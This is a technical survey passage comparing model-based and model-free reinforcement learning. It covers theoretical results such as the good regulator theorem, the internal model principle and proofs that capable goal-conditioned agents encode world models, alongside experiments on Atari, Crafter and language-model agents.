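Learning a model takes computation, and the model's errors can mislead the agent. But a model might let the agent learn from less experience, perform better in the end, or reuse its knowledge on new tasks. The evidence is best for learning from less experience, though even there a model-free agent that uses its data well can match or beat a model-based one.

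### A replay buffer already does much of the work

A model lets an agent learn many times from the same experience, but so does a replay buffer, which Long-Ji Lin introduced to reinforcement learning in 1992. In *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (2019), van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides argue that the buffer is often the better tool. If a model matches every transition the agent has seen, and the agent uses it only to simulate steps it has already taken, the simulated transitions are identical to the stored ones. A less accurate model gives worse data, so a learned model adds nothing when used this way. In the two-room example, replaying the agent's two trips at random would have pulled the estimate for "left" towards 7, just as simulated trips did.

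Van Hasselt and colleagues tested the argument on 26 Atari games. Kaiser and colleagues had built SimPLe, whose policy learned only inside a model that predicted the screen, and had compared it with Rainbow, a strong version of the deep Q-network. But Rainbow's designers had chosen its settings for 50 million steps of experience, and SimPLe had only about 100,000, or two hours of play. Van Hasselt and colleagues made Rainbow replay more transitions per step, start replaying sooner and learn from the next 20 rewards instead of 3. After 100,000 steps, Rainbow's median score was about 25% higher than SimPLe's, and it scored higher on 17 of the 26 games. Rainbow also replayed 3.2 million transitions, while SimPLe simulated 15.2 million.

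A model can make learning unstable where replay would not. Suppose an agent estimates the values of two states as w and 2w, and every reward is zero, so the correct w is 0. If each transition is equally likely to end in either state and γ is 0.99, the target for every update is 0.99 × 1.5w, or 1.485w. An update from the first state moves w away from zero because the target is larger than w, while an update from the second moves it back because the target is smaller than 2w. If more than about 68% of updates start in the first state, w grows without limit. Uniform replay of complete episodes avoids this when the value estimate is linear, as it is here, because the stored transitions lead to each state about as often as updates start there. A model can upset this balance by predicting states that the buffer rarely contains. This does not always cause instability, and SimPLe was stable.

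The objection applies only to using a model to make practice data from stored states. Van Hasselt and colleagues expected models to be more useful for choosing actions. An agent can plan ahead from its current state even if it has never been there before, which a replay buffer can't help with. A wrong prediction also does less harm in planning, because acting on it can expose the error. In a small grid world with four rooms, agents that searched further ahead finished their episodes in fewer steps.

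### What a model can learn that values miss

A model can also predict transitions that the buffer doesn't contain. But a value network generalises to new states too, so it isn't obvious why a model's generalisations should be more useful. *The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Young, Ramesh and colleagues, 2022) gives an answer that a variant of the two-room example can illustrate.

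Suppose the building is one of two types, and nothing in it is random. In type 1, left leads to room A and right to room B. In type 2, it is the other way round. The agent can also ring a bell, which lights a green lamp in type 1 and a red lamp in type 2. Ringing it gives no reward and ends the episode. The agent knows all this, but not which type of building it is in.

The agent rings the bell and sees a green lamp. A model-based learner infers from the colour that the building is type 1, so left is worth 10 and right is worth 4. A Q-learner sets the value of ringing the bell to 0. That value would also be correct if the lamp were red, so the update carries no information about left or right.

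Young and colleagues prove a general version. Both learners start from the same set of candidate environments, which includes the true one, and the optimal Q-values for each. The model-based learner discards the candidates whose transitions contradict the data, while the model-free learner discards the Q-values that violate the Bellman equation on the data. The model-based learner never has more possibilities left than the model-free one, and sometimes has fewer. However, the two do equally well if the candidates include every possible transition table, because no transition is then evidence about any other. The proof also assumes that nothing is random and that the rewards are known.

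The researchers also ran experiments, because neural networks do not start from a list of candidates. In one, the training data covered every move in 3 by 3 mazes with a single wall, but only the moves along the path to the goal in mazes with two walls. As predicted, a Q-network trained on this data chose the wrong direction in some squares, because the right move there had been a poor one in all the single-wall mazes. A Q-network that practised inside a learned model succeeded. The model had learned that a move works unless a wall is in the way, which was still true with two walls.

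The learned model also beat replay in larger mazes and in a game with buttons, where each part of the state depends on only a few others. In an open grid without this structure, the model had to memorise each transition separately. It did worse than replay, and the gap widened as the grid grew.

In a third game, where the agent had to activate several pipes in the right order, agents using some learned models did better than one using a perfect model. The learned models wrongly predicted a partial reward when most of the pipes were active, which gave the agent a partial goal to work toward before it had ever found the full sequence. So a model-based agent's success is not always evidence that its model is accurate.

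### How large the advantage can be in theory

How much experience a model saves depends on the kind of problem. The saving is small when there are finitely many states and the agent observes them exactly. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (Jin, Bubeck and colleagues, 2018) proves a limit on Q-learning's regret, the total reward an agent loses by not following the best policy from the start. With S states, A actions, H steps per episode and T steps in all, this limit grows as √(H³SAT), while the best model-based limit grows as √(H²SAT), ignoring logarithmic factors and terms that matter less as T grows. The limit for Q-learning is therefore √H times higher, or ten times higher with 100-step episodes, however many states there are. In 2020 Zihan Zhang, Yuan Zhou and Xiangyang Ji removed this gap with a modified form of Q-learning.

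These results require the agent to explore carefully. Jin and colleagues' agent adds a bonus to the value of actions it has seldom tried. Q-learning that explores by occasionally acting at random can need a number of episodes that grows exponentially with episode length.

The saving is larger in linear control, a standard problem in engineering. The state is a list of n numbers, x, the agent's action is a list of d numbers, u, and the next state is

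xₜ₊₁ = A·xₜ + B·uₜ + noise

where A and B are unknown matrices. The agent tries to keep a cost low, and the cost depends on the squares of these numbers. Tu and Recht (2018), in *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, compared two ways of evaluating a fixed controller from T steps of data. One estimates the dynamics and calculates the values from them, and the other estimates the values directly. For one family of systems, the squared error of the first shrinks as n²/T and that of the second as n³/T. With ten numbers in the state, the model-free method needs roughly ten times as much data. An intuitive reason is that each transition gives the model-based method n equations, one for each number in the next state, and gives the model-free method only one.

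There is a similar gap in finding a good controller. After N trial runs, the model-based method's excess cost is at most proportional to nd/N. For the model-free method studied, it is at least proportional to nd²/N, even if the method is given a quantity that it would normally have to estimate. These results hold for large amounts of data and assume that the dynamics are linear. The result about finding controllers also assumes that actions carry no penalty. Assuming linear dynamics favours the model-based method, which starts with the correct form of the dynamics and only has to estimate the numbers.

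The gap can also be exponential. *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) defines a model-free algorithm as one that receives information about a state only through the values that a given set of functions, such as candidate Q-functions, assigns to it. If two states have the same values under every function in the set, the algorithm can't tell them apart. Suppose the building has 20 doors in a row, and only one sequence of lefts and rights leads to the reward. The entrance hall has 20 bells, and each one lights a green or red lamp to show the correct direction at one door. A model-based learner can ring each bell once and then walk to the reward. A model-free algorithm can't distinguish green from red, because both have a value of zero, so it has to search through more than a million possible sequences.

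Sun and colleagues prove that, for some families of problems, a model-based learner needs a number of episodes that is polynomial in the episode length H, while any model-free algorithm needs on the order of 2ᴴ. But the model-based learner is given a set of candidate models that includes the true one, which they point out can be a much stronger assumption than having a set of candidate values that includes the true ones. The result also depends on their definition of "model-free". With a rich enough set of functions, the functions' values identify the whole state and the proof no longer applies. For example, a deep Q-network that receives the camera image has access to the lamp's colour, although its update still does nothing in particular to connect the colour with the doors.

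### What experiments have found

*Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer* (Walker, Vértes and colleagues, 2023), a DeepMind study, separated what a model contributes during exploration from what it contributes afterwards. The experiment used Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game with 22 achievements. Agents first explored for 150 million steps without the game's rewards, receiving a bonus for finding unfamiliar scenes instead. They then had a million steps to learn with the game's rewards. In each phase the agent was either a version of MuZero or a Q-learner with a similar network.

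| Exploring without rewards | Learning with rewards | Reward after a million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based | Model-based | 12.7 |
| Model-free | Model-based | 9.3 |
| None | Model-based | 8.5 |
| Model-free | Model-free | 6.9 |
| Model-based | Model-free | 5.0 |

Human experts average 14.3. Using a model in both phases worked best, and using one only for exploration gave the lowest reward. The Q-learner could take over the parts of the network that process images and suggest actions, but it could not use the part that predicts. Walker and colleagues then reset parts of the best agent before the second phase. Resetting either the predictive parts or the policy lowered its performance, so the agent had transferred learned behavior as well as knowledge of the game. The model-based agent also searched before each move, so it is hard to say how much of its lead came from knowing the dynamics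 and how much from the search.

The benefit was smaller in robotics. On a simulated desk with the same objects in both phases, exploring first helped the model-based agent learn faster but not reach a higher final level. In a benchmark with new objects in the second phase, exploring first helped the model-based agent only slightly, and only early on. Agents that had explored without a model did worse than an agent that started from scratch. Knowing how the robot's arm moves was apparently not enough when the objects had changed.

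The best recent comparison uses Craftax-classic, a fast near-copy of the game Crafter. After one million steps, Dedieu and colleagues' model-based agent earned 67% of the maximum reward, while their best model-free agent earned 55.5%. Human experts average 65.0%. On a much harder version of the game, the model-based agent earned 5.4% and the model-free agent 4.6%.

This is good evidence that a model can reduce the experience an agent needs, but adding one did not automatically help. The model-free agent beat DreamerV3, which had reached 53.2%. The team's first model-based agent, which used a standard transformer as its model and trained its policy only in imagination, earned just 31.9%. It overtook the model-free agent only after the team also trained the policy on real experience and changed how the model encodes images. The final version's encoder cuts each image into patches that match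 the squares of the game's grid. With slightly larger patches, the reward fell to 45.5%, well below the model-free agent's.

The limit of a million steps also favours the model-based agent, which took nearly 13 hours to train, while the model-free agent took 15 minutes. At that rate, the model-free agent could have collected about 50 million steps in 13 hours on comparable hardware. That might well be the better use of the computer in a fast simulator, but saving steps matters much more on a real robot, where each step takes time and can break something.

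Neither model-based nor model-free methods have a general advantage in final performance. Tu and Recht cite a rule of thumb from the 2010s that model-free methods end up better, because errors in a model lead to worse behaviour. MuZero is a strong counterexample because it matched AlphaZero using a learned model. But Dedieu and colleagues note that on Atari games with limited data, well-tuned model-free agents can still beat more elaborate model-based ones, as van Hasselt and colleagues had argued.

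### Language-model agents that predict what happens next

A language model learns to predict text before it learns to act. When developers then train it as an agent with reinforcement learning, they usually apply the training only to the text it writes itself. If it runs a command and gets an error message, it can read the message, but the training does not ask it to predict one. Wolfe, in *Agentic World Models*, describes several methods that add this prediction. One of them, ECHO, trains agents that work in a computer terminal. It minimises

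L = L_RL + λ · L_env

L_RL is the usual reinforcement learning loss. L_env is high when the agent gave a low probability to the text the terminal returned. The weight λ works best between 0.01 and 0.05. The extra term adds almost no computation because the network already produces the required probabilities.

A failed command earns no reward, but the terminal's response is evidence about how the environment works. In the standard method that ECHO builds on, an agent makes several attempts at each task and learns from the differences between their rewards. If every attempt fails, there are no differences to learn from. With ECHO, the agent can still learn from what the terminal returned.

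Adding the prediction term doubled the pass rates of Qwen3 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a hard set of terminal tasks. With it, agents with 8 billion parameters reached the standard method's best level in 1.5 to 2.3 times fewer training steps. Reinforcement learning alone barely changed the agents' ability to predict the terminal's output.

If λ is too high, the agent drifts towards commands that achieve little but have predictable results. Training on prediction alone improved agents on familiar tasks but stalled on harder ones, because the agents were mostly learning to predict the results of their own malformed commands. A follow-up, *True Agents Model the World*, trained agents to write programs in Forth, a little-used language. The agents did better when they predicted only the results of running code than when they also predicted pages of documentation, which they could memorise. In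 a web-search task, agents showed signs of overfitting after a single pass through the training tasks. Wolfe reports that training on Forth also improved performance on web search and on the word game Wordle, but reduced it on tasks that required combining many tools.

These agents are not designed to consult their predictions before acting. The same network predicts and acts, and the extra training in prediction changes what it represents. (MR.Q, a model-free agent for games and robot control, uses prediction for a similar purpose.) The gains are therefore evidence that learning to predict helps an agent, but not that the agent plans with what it has learned.

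### Can a prediction add information?

Some research suggests the opposite. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that write machine-learning programs, run them and keep the best. Running one program can take hours, so some agents ask a language model to predict how two programs would perform, then run only the one predicted to do better. Lee and colleagues propose training a network to pick the better program directly. They call this network a world reward model, although it does not predict next states.

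They prove that predicting first can't beat the best direct choice. Let X be everything the selector can read before the programs run, which is mainly the task and the code. Let ηₖ(X) be the probability that program k wins, given X, and πₖ(X) the probability that the selector picks it. The prediction comes from X alone, so given X, the selector's choice is independent of what would really happen. Its chance of being right is therefore

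Σₖ πₖ(X) · ηₖ(X) ≤ maxₖ ηₖ(X)

If program 1 wins with probability 0.7 and the selector picks it 80% of the time, the selector is right with probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. Always picking program 1 would give 0.7. More prediction or reasoning can't raise the 0.7 without new evidence, such as the result of running part of a program.

The theorem is correct, but it concerns the information available, not the computation needed to use it. A chess position and the rules already determine the best move, so search adds no information in this sense. Yet MuZero played Go better the longer it searched. The theorem's limit applies to an ideal selector that extracts everything relevant from X, and a real network may fall well short of it. As Lee and colleagues note, the theorem does not compare networks of the same size, and reasoning at decision time can bring a network closer to the limit.

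The theorem also takes the ideal choice as given and doesn't address how the selector learns to make it or how much data that requires. An agent can learn about its environment during training, so one trained on error messages may judge a new program better than one trained only on rewards, even though both read the same code when they decide. The theorem therefore does not conflict with ECHO's results.

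Lee and colleagues also show how training on prediction could go wrong. Suppose running a program produces one bit that records success and ten irrelevant bits. Program 1 succeeds 80% of the time and program 2 only 30%, but each irrelevant bit is on 10% of the time for program 1 and 90% for program 2. If a model must use a single probability for all eleven bits, the best fit is about 0.16 for program 1 and 0.85 for program 2, so it ranks the worse program higher every time. A model with a separate probability for success would avoid the mistake. The example is artificial, but a network that has to predict a long log could similarly use most of its capacity on lines that don't affect the decision.

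In one study, a network with 9 billion parameters learned from 5,000 pairs of programs that had already run. It chose the better program in 79.4% of 12,438 other pairs, while general language models did so in 53% to 62%. It was right 71.5% of the time when neither program in a pair had appeared in training. Used inside three agents, it cut the average time per task by a factor of 4.4 to 7.5. One agent's average score rose, and the other two stayed within 0.01 of their original scores, although each result came from a single run on each of ten tasks.

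These results support training on real outcomes more than they support skipping the prediction. Before this training, the same network also chose directly, but it was right only 54.5% of the time. The language models that predicted first had not trained on the 5,000 pairs. A fairer test would train a second network of the same size to predict what happened in those runs and compare the two.

### The case for each research programme

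The most ambitious case for learned models is *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. He noted that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while reinforcement learning needs an enormous number of trials. He argued that people learn faster because they already have a model of the world, which they learn mostly by watching. Observations are plentiful and detailed, while a reward is one number that may arrive rarely.

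LeCun therefore proposed an agent that learns its model mainly from observation, with as little trial and error as possible. A cost module, partly fixed and partly learned, rates how undesirable each predicted state is, and the agent searches for actions that keep the predicted cost low. Once it has solved a problem this way, it can train a policy to produce the same solution without the search. The model predicts an abstract representation of what comes next instead of every pixel, so it can leave out details such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind. The paper reported no experiments. Dreamer 4, which learned most of its model of Minecraft from video without recorded actions, supports the claim that an agent can learn a lot from observation, although unlike LeCun's agent it reconstructs images and trains its policy with rewards.

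The case for model-free learning starts with its simplicity. Jin and colleagues argue that model-free methods are more flexible, because it is often easier to specify a value function or policy than a model of the whole environment. They also need less storage, because a transition table needs an entry for every combination of state, action and next state. A model-free agent has no model whose errors a planner could exploit, and it can use all its capacity for what affects reward. LeCun's abstract representations partly address this last point, but a model that learns without rewards has to discard details before it is clear which ones the agent will need.

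Which of the two approaches is more useful also depends on how often the task will change. Lee and colleagues' network learned to pick the program with the better test score. If its users instead wanted the program that needs less memory, they would have to collect new examples and retrain the network. A model that accurately predicted each run would already predict its memory use, so they could compare the programs without retraining.

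## Does success at a single goal require a world model?

Brooks based his case against models on working robots. His essay *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) describes robots that his group at MIT built in layers. The bottom layer of one robot, Allen, turned sonar readings directly into movements away from anything nearby. Once that worked, the group added a layer that made Allen wander, and then one that sent it towards distant places it could detect. Each layer connected sensing to action, and no layer built a map for the others to use.

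Another robot, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from people's offices. Once its can-finder had lined it up with a can, the arm's controller began to reach when it detected that the wheels had stopped, without any message from the can-finder. The hand closed when something broke a beam between its fingers. If somebody took the can away at the last moment, the hand would stay open, and Herbert would have no outdated belief to correct. When Brooks said the world is its own best model, he meant that an agent that can look again doesn't need to keep a description of the world up to date.

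The method works when the robot can sense the facts that matter. Herbert kept almost nothing in memory, so it could not avoid desks it had already cleared or work out a short route around the building. Its engineers also built in a good deal of knowledge, such as that stationary wheels mean a can is probably within reach. The robots therefore show that an agent can do a job without planning or an explicit model. They do not show that its rules carry no information about the world, and Brooks did not claim this. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes his later protest that he had rejected the representation schemes of traditional AI, and that a robot could still have partial models of the world.

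### The good regulator theorem

An older argument supports the opposite conclusion. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to prove that successful control requires a model, and hoped neuroscientists could learn from it what the brain must do. According to *Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), people usually take the theorem as a strong argument that AI needs model-based methods.

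The theorem concerns a system in state S, a regulator that takes action R, and an outcome Z. Conant and Ashby assume that the states have fixed probabilities, that the regulator's action can depend on the state itself, and that state and action together determine the outcome. They call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) · log₂ p(z)

Entropy measures unpredictability in bits, and it is zero when the outcome is always the same.

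Suppose each day is cold, mild or hot with equal probability, and an air-conditioning unit can heat, cool or do nothing. The right choice makes the room comfortable. One regulator chooses correctly on mild and hot days, but on cold days it tosses a coin to decide between heating and doing nothing, and doing nothing leaves the room chilly. The room is then comfortable with probability 5/6 and chilly with probability 1/6, so the entropy of the room's state is about 0.65 bits. Always heating on cold days reduces the entropy to zero.

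The proof generalises this example. If a regulator sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another in the same state, it can lower the entropy by always producing whichever of the two is more common overall. An optimal regulator therefore produces only one outcome in each state. It might still choose at random between two actions that have the same effect, such as turning on either of two identical heaters, but Conant and Ashby count this as unnecessary complexity. The simplest optimal regulator takes exactly one action in each state, so R = h(S) for some function h.

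That function is all they mean by a model. Reinforcement learning researchers would call it a deterministic policy, and "go left" in the two-room building qualifies. John Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), objects that a regulator which just copied the state to its output would count as a model of the state. He adds that the proof lets the regulator see the state perfectly, so it never has to reconstruct anything. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* notes that h can even be constant. In a climate where every day is cold and heating always makes the room comfortable, the best regulator heats every day, and its actions carry no information about the weather. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee success, since a thermostat that reliably heated the room to 350°F would achieve low entropy.

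The theorem has another gap when applied to world models because, as *Seven Ways to Improve the Internal Model Principle* notes, it treats the environment as a series of independent random draws. An action has no effect on the next state, so the regulator has no interesting transition function to model.

In Wentworth's repaired version, the regulator receives some information, X, and stores a summary of it, M. Later it receives a second piece of information, Y, which determines the "game", meaning how its action and the state combine to produce a payoff. It must then choose its action using only M and Y.

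Suppose X is a forecast that gives the chance of rain, and Y is the offer of a bet on rain. If every bet is at even odds, the regulator needs to store only whether the chance was above 50%. If bets can come at any odds, some will be worth taking at a 70% chance of rain but not at 60%, so the regulator has to store the exact figure. It needs nothing else from the forecast, and Wentworth assumes it stores only what it needs. He proves that M, what the regulator stores, must then be equivalent to the probability distribution of the state given X, provided that any two different distributions require different actions for at least one possible value of Y.

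This M is inside the regulator and is much closer to what people normally mean by a model. But it is a belief about the state, and it covers what actions do only if the "state" is defined to include the rules of the environment. The result also depends on the variety of games. A regulator that faced only even bets could discard almost everything about the forecast.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, instead keep the claim that every good regulator has a model and change what counts as a model. They call an agent a good regulator if there is a set of acceptable joint states that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. They prove that an observer can then interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about which environment states are possible, and that these beliefs update consistently as input arrives. However, the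 beliefs may be trivial. A robot with no memory has only one internal state, so its "belief" never changes. Virgo and colleagues use this to explain how many simple robots manage without any apparent model, and they stress that the observer imposes the beliefs from outside. Their theorem is thus closer to Savage's "as if" beliefs than to evidence about what an agent has learned.

### The internal model principle

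The internal model principle, a result from control theory, does involve change over time. Bruce Francis and W. M. Wonham published a version for linear systems in 1976, and Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, restates it using only sets and functions.

Suppose a room should stay at 20 degrees but loses 2 degrees an hour. The heater adds u degrees an hour, and its controller senses only the error e, which is how many degrees too cold the room is. One simple rule is u = 0.5e. With this rule the room settles at 16 degrees, because the heater replaces the lost 2 degrees only when the error is 4. A larger multiplier would reduce the error but never remove it. Now let the controller also store a number, m, and update it every hour:

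u = 0.5e + m

m ← m + 0.1e

The number m stops changing only when the error is zero. At that point m equals 2, so the heater replaces all the lost heat and the room stays at exactly 20 degrees. Engineers call this stored number an integrator.

If the heat loss instead rises and falls in a smooth daily wave, m always lags behind it. To hold the error at zero, the heater has to follow the same wave. But the error is the controller's only input, and an error that stays at zero contains no information about the wave, so the controller has to generate the wave itself, for example with two stored numbers that cycle every 24 hours. It can learn the wave's size and timing from past errors, but its own dynamics must have the right period. With constant heat loss, the dynamics to copy are "stay the same", which is what m does when the error is zero.

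Wonham's theorem puts this in general terms. Let x be the combined state of the controller and everything else, let α be the rule that gives the next combined state, and let γ(x) be the controller's part of x. While the error is zero, the controller runs by a rule of its own, α_C, and

α_C(γ(x)) = γ(α(x))

In words, stepping the controller forward by itself gives the same result as stepping the whole system forward and then looking at the controller. Wonham also assumes that any two different states of the outside world eventually lead to different controller states. Each outside state therefore has its own controller state, so an observer could track the outside world by watching only the controller.

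That is more of a model than the good regulator theorem provides, because it includes how the outside world changes. But the "outside world" here is only the source of the signal that the controller has to follow or cancel, and the controller's actions don't affect it. The heater's internal clock can predict the heat loss at 3 a.m., but not what would happen to the room if the heater were off. A transition function has to predict what would happen after every possible action.

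The result also depends on what the controller can sense. If a meter measured the heat loss directly, the controller could set u equal to the reading and would need no clock. Conant and Ashby thought this kind of control superior, giving the example of a cow whose body generates heat when cold air reaches its skin, before its blood has cooled. But such a controller has to be calibrated exactly. If the heater loses 10% of its power, it supplies 1.8 degrees an hour instead of 2, and the room cools by 0.2 degrees every hour. A controller that responds to the error would correct this. Wonham argues that control can stay perfect through such changes only if it has both error feedback and an internal model. A controller that only has to keep the room within a degree of the target may need neither the clock nor the integrator.

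Some critics think the principle is close to circular. *The Internal Model Principle*, an introduction for non-specialists, explains that one of the principle's assumptions amounts to counting two outside states as different only if the controller eventually behaves differently in them. When a reader commented that the theorem seemed to assume its conclusion, the introduction's author largely agreed, and replied that the substantive claim is that real controllers meet the assumptions. *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (2024) argues that both this principle and the good regulator theorem define a model so loosely that the definition covers systems that don't use one. On its account, a real model has to make predictions that represent things in the target system in a usable form. The heater's 24-hour clock arguably passes that test, but the single number m is harder to see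 as a prediction of anything.

### How much one optimal policy reveals

Conant, Ashby and Wonham asked whether a controller has a model. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) gives the exact amount of information an optimal policy carries about its environment.

Their environment has n states and m actions. The agent sees the state exactly, has no memory and always takes the same action in the same state. For each of the nm pairs of state and action, the transition function gives n probabilities. These add up to 1, so only n − 1 are free to vary, which makes nm(n − 1) free numbers in all.

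Now imagine an observer who knows the reward for being in each state but not the transition function, and who considers every possible transition function equally likely. This starting assumption is called a uniform prior. The observer then learns which policy is optimal. The information gained is exactly

I(environment; optimal policy) = n · log₂ m bits

Each bit halves the range of environments that remain possible. The formula holds for any reward function that varies between states. It also holds whether the agent maximises discounted reward, total reward over a fixed period or long-run average reward, so looking further ahead doesn't make the policy more informative.

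The proof starts with any two policies, π₁ and π₂, and an environment in which π₁ is optimal. In every state where the two policies choose different actions, it swaps the transition probabilities of those two actions. In the new environment, π₂ moves between states exactly as π₁ did in the old one, and every other policy likewise has a counterpart that performs as well as that policy did before. So π₂ is optimal in the new environment. The swap only reorders the transition probabilities, and repeating it restores the original environment. The environments where π₁ is optimal therefore take up exactly as much of the space of possible environments as those where π₂ is optimal.

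It remains to rule out ties. The difference in value between two policies is an analytic function of the transition probabilities, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. It is not zero everywhere, because in an environment where one action leads straight to the state with the highest reward and every other action leads to a random state, a policy that takes that one action does better than a policy that doesn't. Ties therefore have probability zero under the uniform prior.

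An agent with m options in each of n states has mⁿ possible policies. These policies divide the space of environments into mⁿ regions of equal size, so an observer who learns the agent's policy also learns which region contains the true environment. The observer therefore gains log₂(mⁿ) = n log₂ m bits of information about the environment.

In the two-room building, the optimal choice between left and right gives an observer one bit of information, which is that left leads to room A more often than right does. An observer with a uniform prior would first expect each action to lead to A half the time. After learning that "go left" is optimal, the observer would expect left to lead to A 2/3 of the time and right 1/3 of the time. The true probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, but the observer can't infer them from the policy, because the same policy would be optimal if they were 0.51 and 0.49.

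With 20 states and 5 actions, an optimal policy contains 20 × log₂ 5, or about 46 bits. The transition function has 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 free parameters, or about 41 for each bit in the policy. This ratio increases in larger environments because the policy's information grows in proportion to the number of states, while the number of parameters grows roughly with the square of the number of states. With 1,000 states and 5 actions, the policy contains about 2,300 bits and the transition function has about 5 million parameters.

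An agent with one goal therefore has to get some facts about its environment right, but far fewer than a world model contains. Many environments with quite different transition functions share the same optimal policy, and being good at the one goal gives the agent no reason to tell them apart. (Agents that must achieve many goals are in a different position.)

The uniform prior matters because it makes the actions interchangeable, so the observer has no reason to expect one to be better than another before learning the policy. Harwood and colleagues show that every prior with this symmetry gives the same answer and that no prior gives a higher one. A table listing one of 5 actions for each of 20 states takes about 46 bits to write down, so it can't carry more information than that, and it can carry less if the observer already knows something. If an observer is 90% sure that left is better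 than right, learning the optimal choice provides 0.47 bits on average, compared with 1 bit if the two were equally likely.

Under a uniform prior, almost every environment also lets any action lead to any state. In mazes and board games, an action can lead to only some states, and several actions often lead to the same one. Several policies can therefore tie for best, and learning one of them may reveal less about the environment.

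The assumption of optimality connects the policy to the environment. A policy chosen by rolling dice also takes 46 bits to write down, but it carries no information about where actions lead. The observer also needs to know the reward, because "go left" would reveal nothing about the building to an observer who didn't know which room gave more reward. If the agent picked the better action only 90% of the time, its choice would carry 0.53 bits of information. Harwood and colleagues leave the general case of nearly optimal policies to future work, along with agents that have memory or can't see the full state.

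Their figure also applies only to the policy. A trained network may hold much more information about its environment than its choices reveal, including the value estimates it used to make those choices.

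## Does success at many goals require a world model?

An agent with a single goal makes one choice in each state, so with m actions its policy contains at most log₂ m bits of information per state about the environment. An agent that can pursue many goals makes a choice in each state for every goal, and each choice can add information. Richens and colleagues prove that with enough goals of the right kind, these choices determine the whole transition function to within a known error.

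### The setting and the theorem

The theorem concerns a goal-conditioned agent, which takes as input a goal and the history of states and actions. Its environment is a Markov decision process without rewards or a discount factor, because the goals replace them. Richens and colleagues assume finitely many states, at least two actions, transition probabilities that never change, and an agent that sees the state exactly. They also assume that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, which excludes environments where something can break permanently.

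A basic goal consists of a set of desired states or actions and a time (now, the next step or eventually). Basic goals can form a sequence that the agent must complete in order. The goal depth, n, is the number of basic goals in the sequence. A goal can also offer alternative sequences, and completing any one of them counts as success. For example, a robot that has to clean the kitchen and the living room in either order, then return to its charger, can choose between two sequences of depth 3.

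The failure rate, δ, compares the agent with the best possible agent:

chance that the agent achieves the goal ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance

If the best possible agent can repair a certain machine 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must repair it at least 72% of the time.

Suppose that a deterministic agent meets this standard for every goal of depth n or less. Its policy then determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with

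|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 when n = 51 and 0.033 when n = 501. The bound can be small even for a poor agent if its goals are deep enough. With δ = 0.9, the agent may have only a tenth of the best possible chance of success, but the bound at n = 501 is still 0.1.

The guarantee is weakest for rare events. If P = 0.01, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error bound is about 0.015, which is larger than P itself, so an agent this capable can still act as if the event never happens.

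### How the agent's first move reveals a probability

Suppose a robot pulls at a stiff door, and each pull opens it with probability 0.3. An observer who wants to find out this number gives the robot a goal with two alternatives:

- Raise the left arm, then pull the closed door ten times and have it open at most k times.
- Raise the right arm, then pull the closed door ten times and have it open more than k times.

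The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so the best it can do is start with the arm that goes with the likelier outcome. There is no deadline, and the robot can always get back to the closed door, so its chance of success depends only on its first move and the probability that the door opens.

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
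| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | Right arm |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | Right arm |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | Left arm |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | Left arm |

An optimal robot switches arms between k = 2 and k = 3. Switching there is optimal only if the door opens with a probability between about 0.26 and 0.36. With 100 pulls instead of ten, the range would be about a tenth as wide.

An imperfect robot may pick the less likely alternative, but only if that alternative's chance is at least 1 − δ times the other's. The two chances add up to 1, so the less likely one must be at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). For δ = 0.1 this minimum is 0.47, so the robot still has to switch between k = 2 and k = 3. For δ = 0.5 it is 0.33, so the robot could already raise its left arm at k = 2, or still raise its right arm at k = 3. It couldn't raise its left arm at k = 1 or its right arm at k = 4, so the switch still gives a rough estimate.

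The general proof follows the same reasoning. Let X be the number of openings in N pulls. Its mean is NP and its standard deviation is σ = √(NP(1 − P)). Let k* be the smallest k for which the agent picks "at most k". At k* − 1 it picked "more than k* − 1", which is the same as "at least k*". Therefore

Pr(X ≤ k*) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ) and Pr(X ≥ k*) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ)

If k* were far from the mean, one of these two chances would be too small. A version of Chebyshev's inequality makes this exact: the chance that X is t or more standard deviations above its mean is at most 1/(1 + t²), and the same goes for below. So k* can be at most t standard deviations from the mean, where 1/(1 + t²) = (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), which gives t = 1/√(1 − δ). Dividing by N,

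|k*/N − P| ≤ √( P(1 − P) / (N(1 − δ)) )

Each pull takes two sub-goals, one for pulling the closed door and one for the outcome, and the raised arm adds one more, so N pulls give a goal of depth n = 2N + 1. Substituting N = (n − 1)/2 gives the bound in the theorem. A depth of 51 means 25 pulls, and a depth of 501 means 250.

The observer repeats this for every combination of state, action and next state, or 2,000 times in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Nobody has to carry out the pulls, because the procedure uses only the agent's first move for each goal. The proof uses only about N goals for each transition, so the agent doesn't have to be good at every goal up to depth n. Recovering the dynamics from an agent's Q-values is a separate problem.

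### Agents that look only one step ahead

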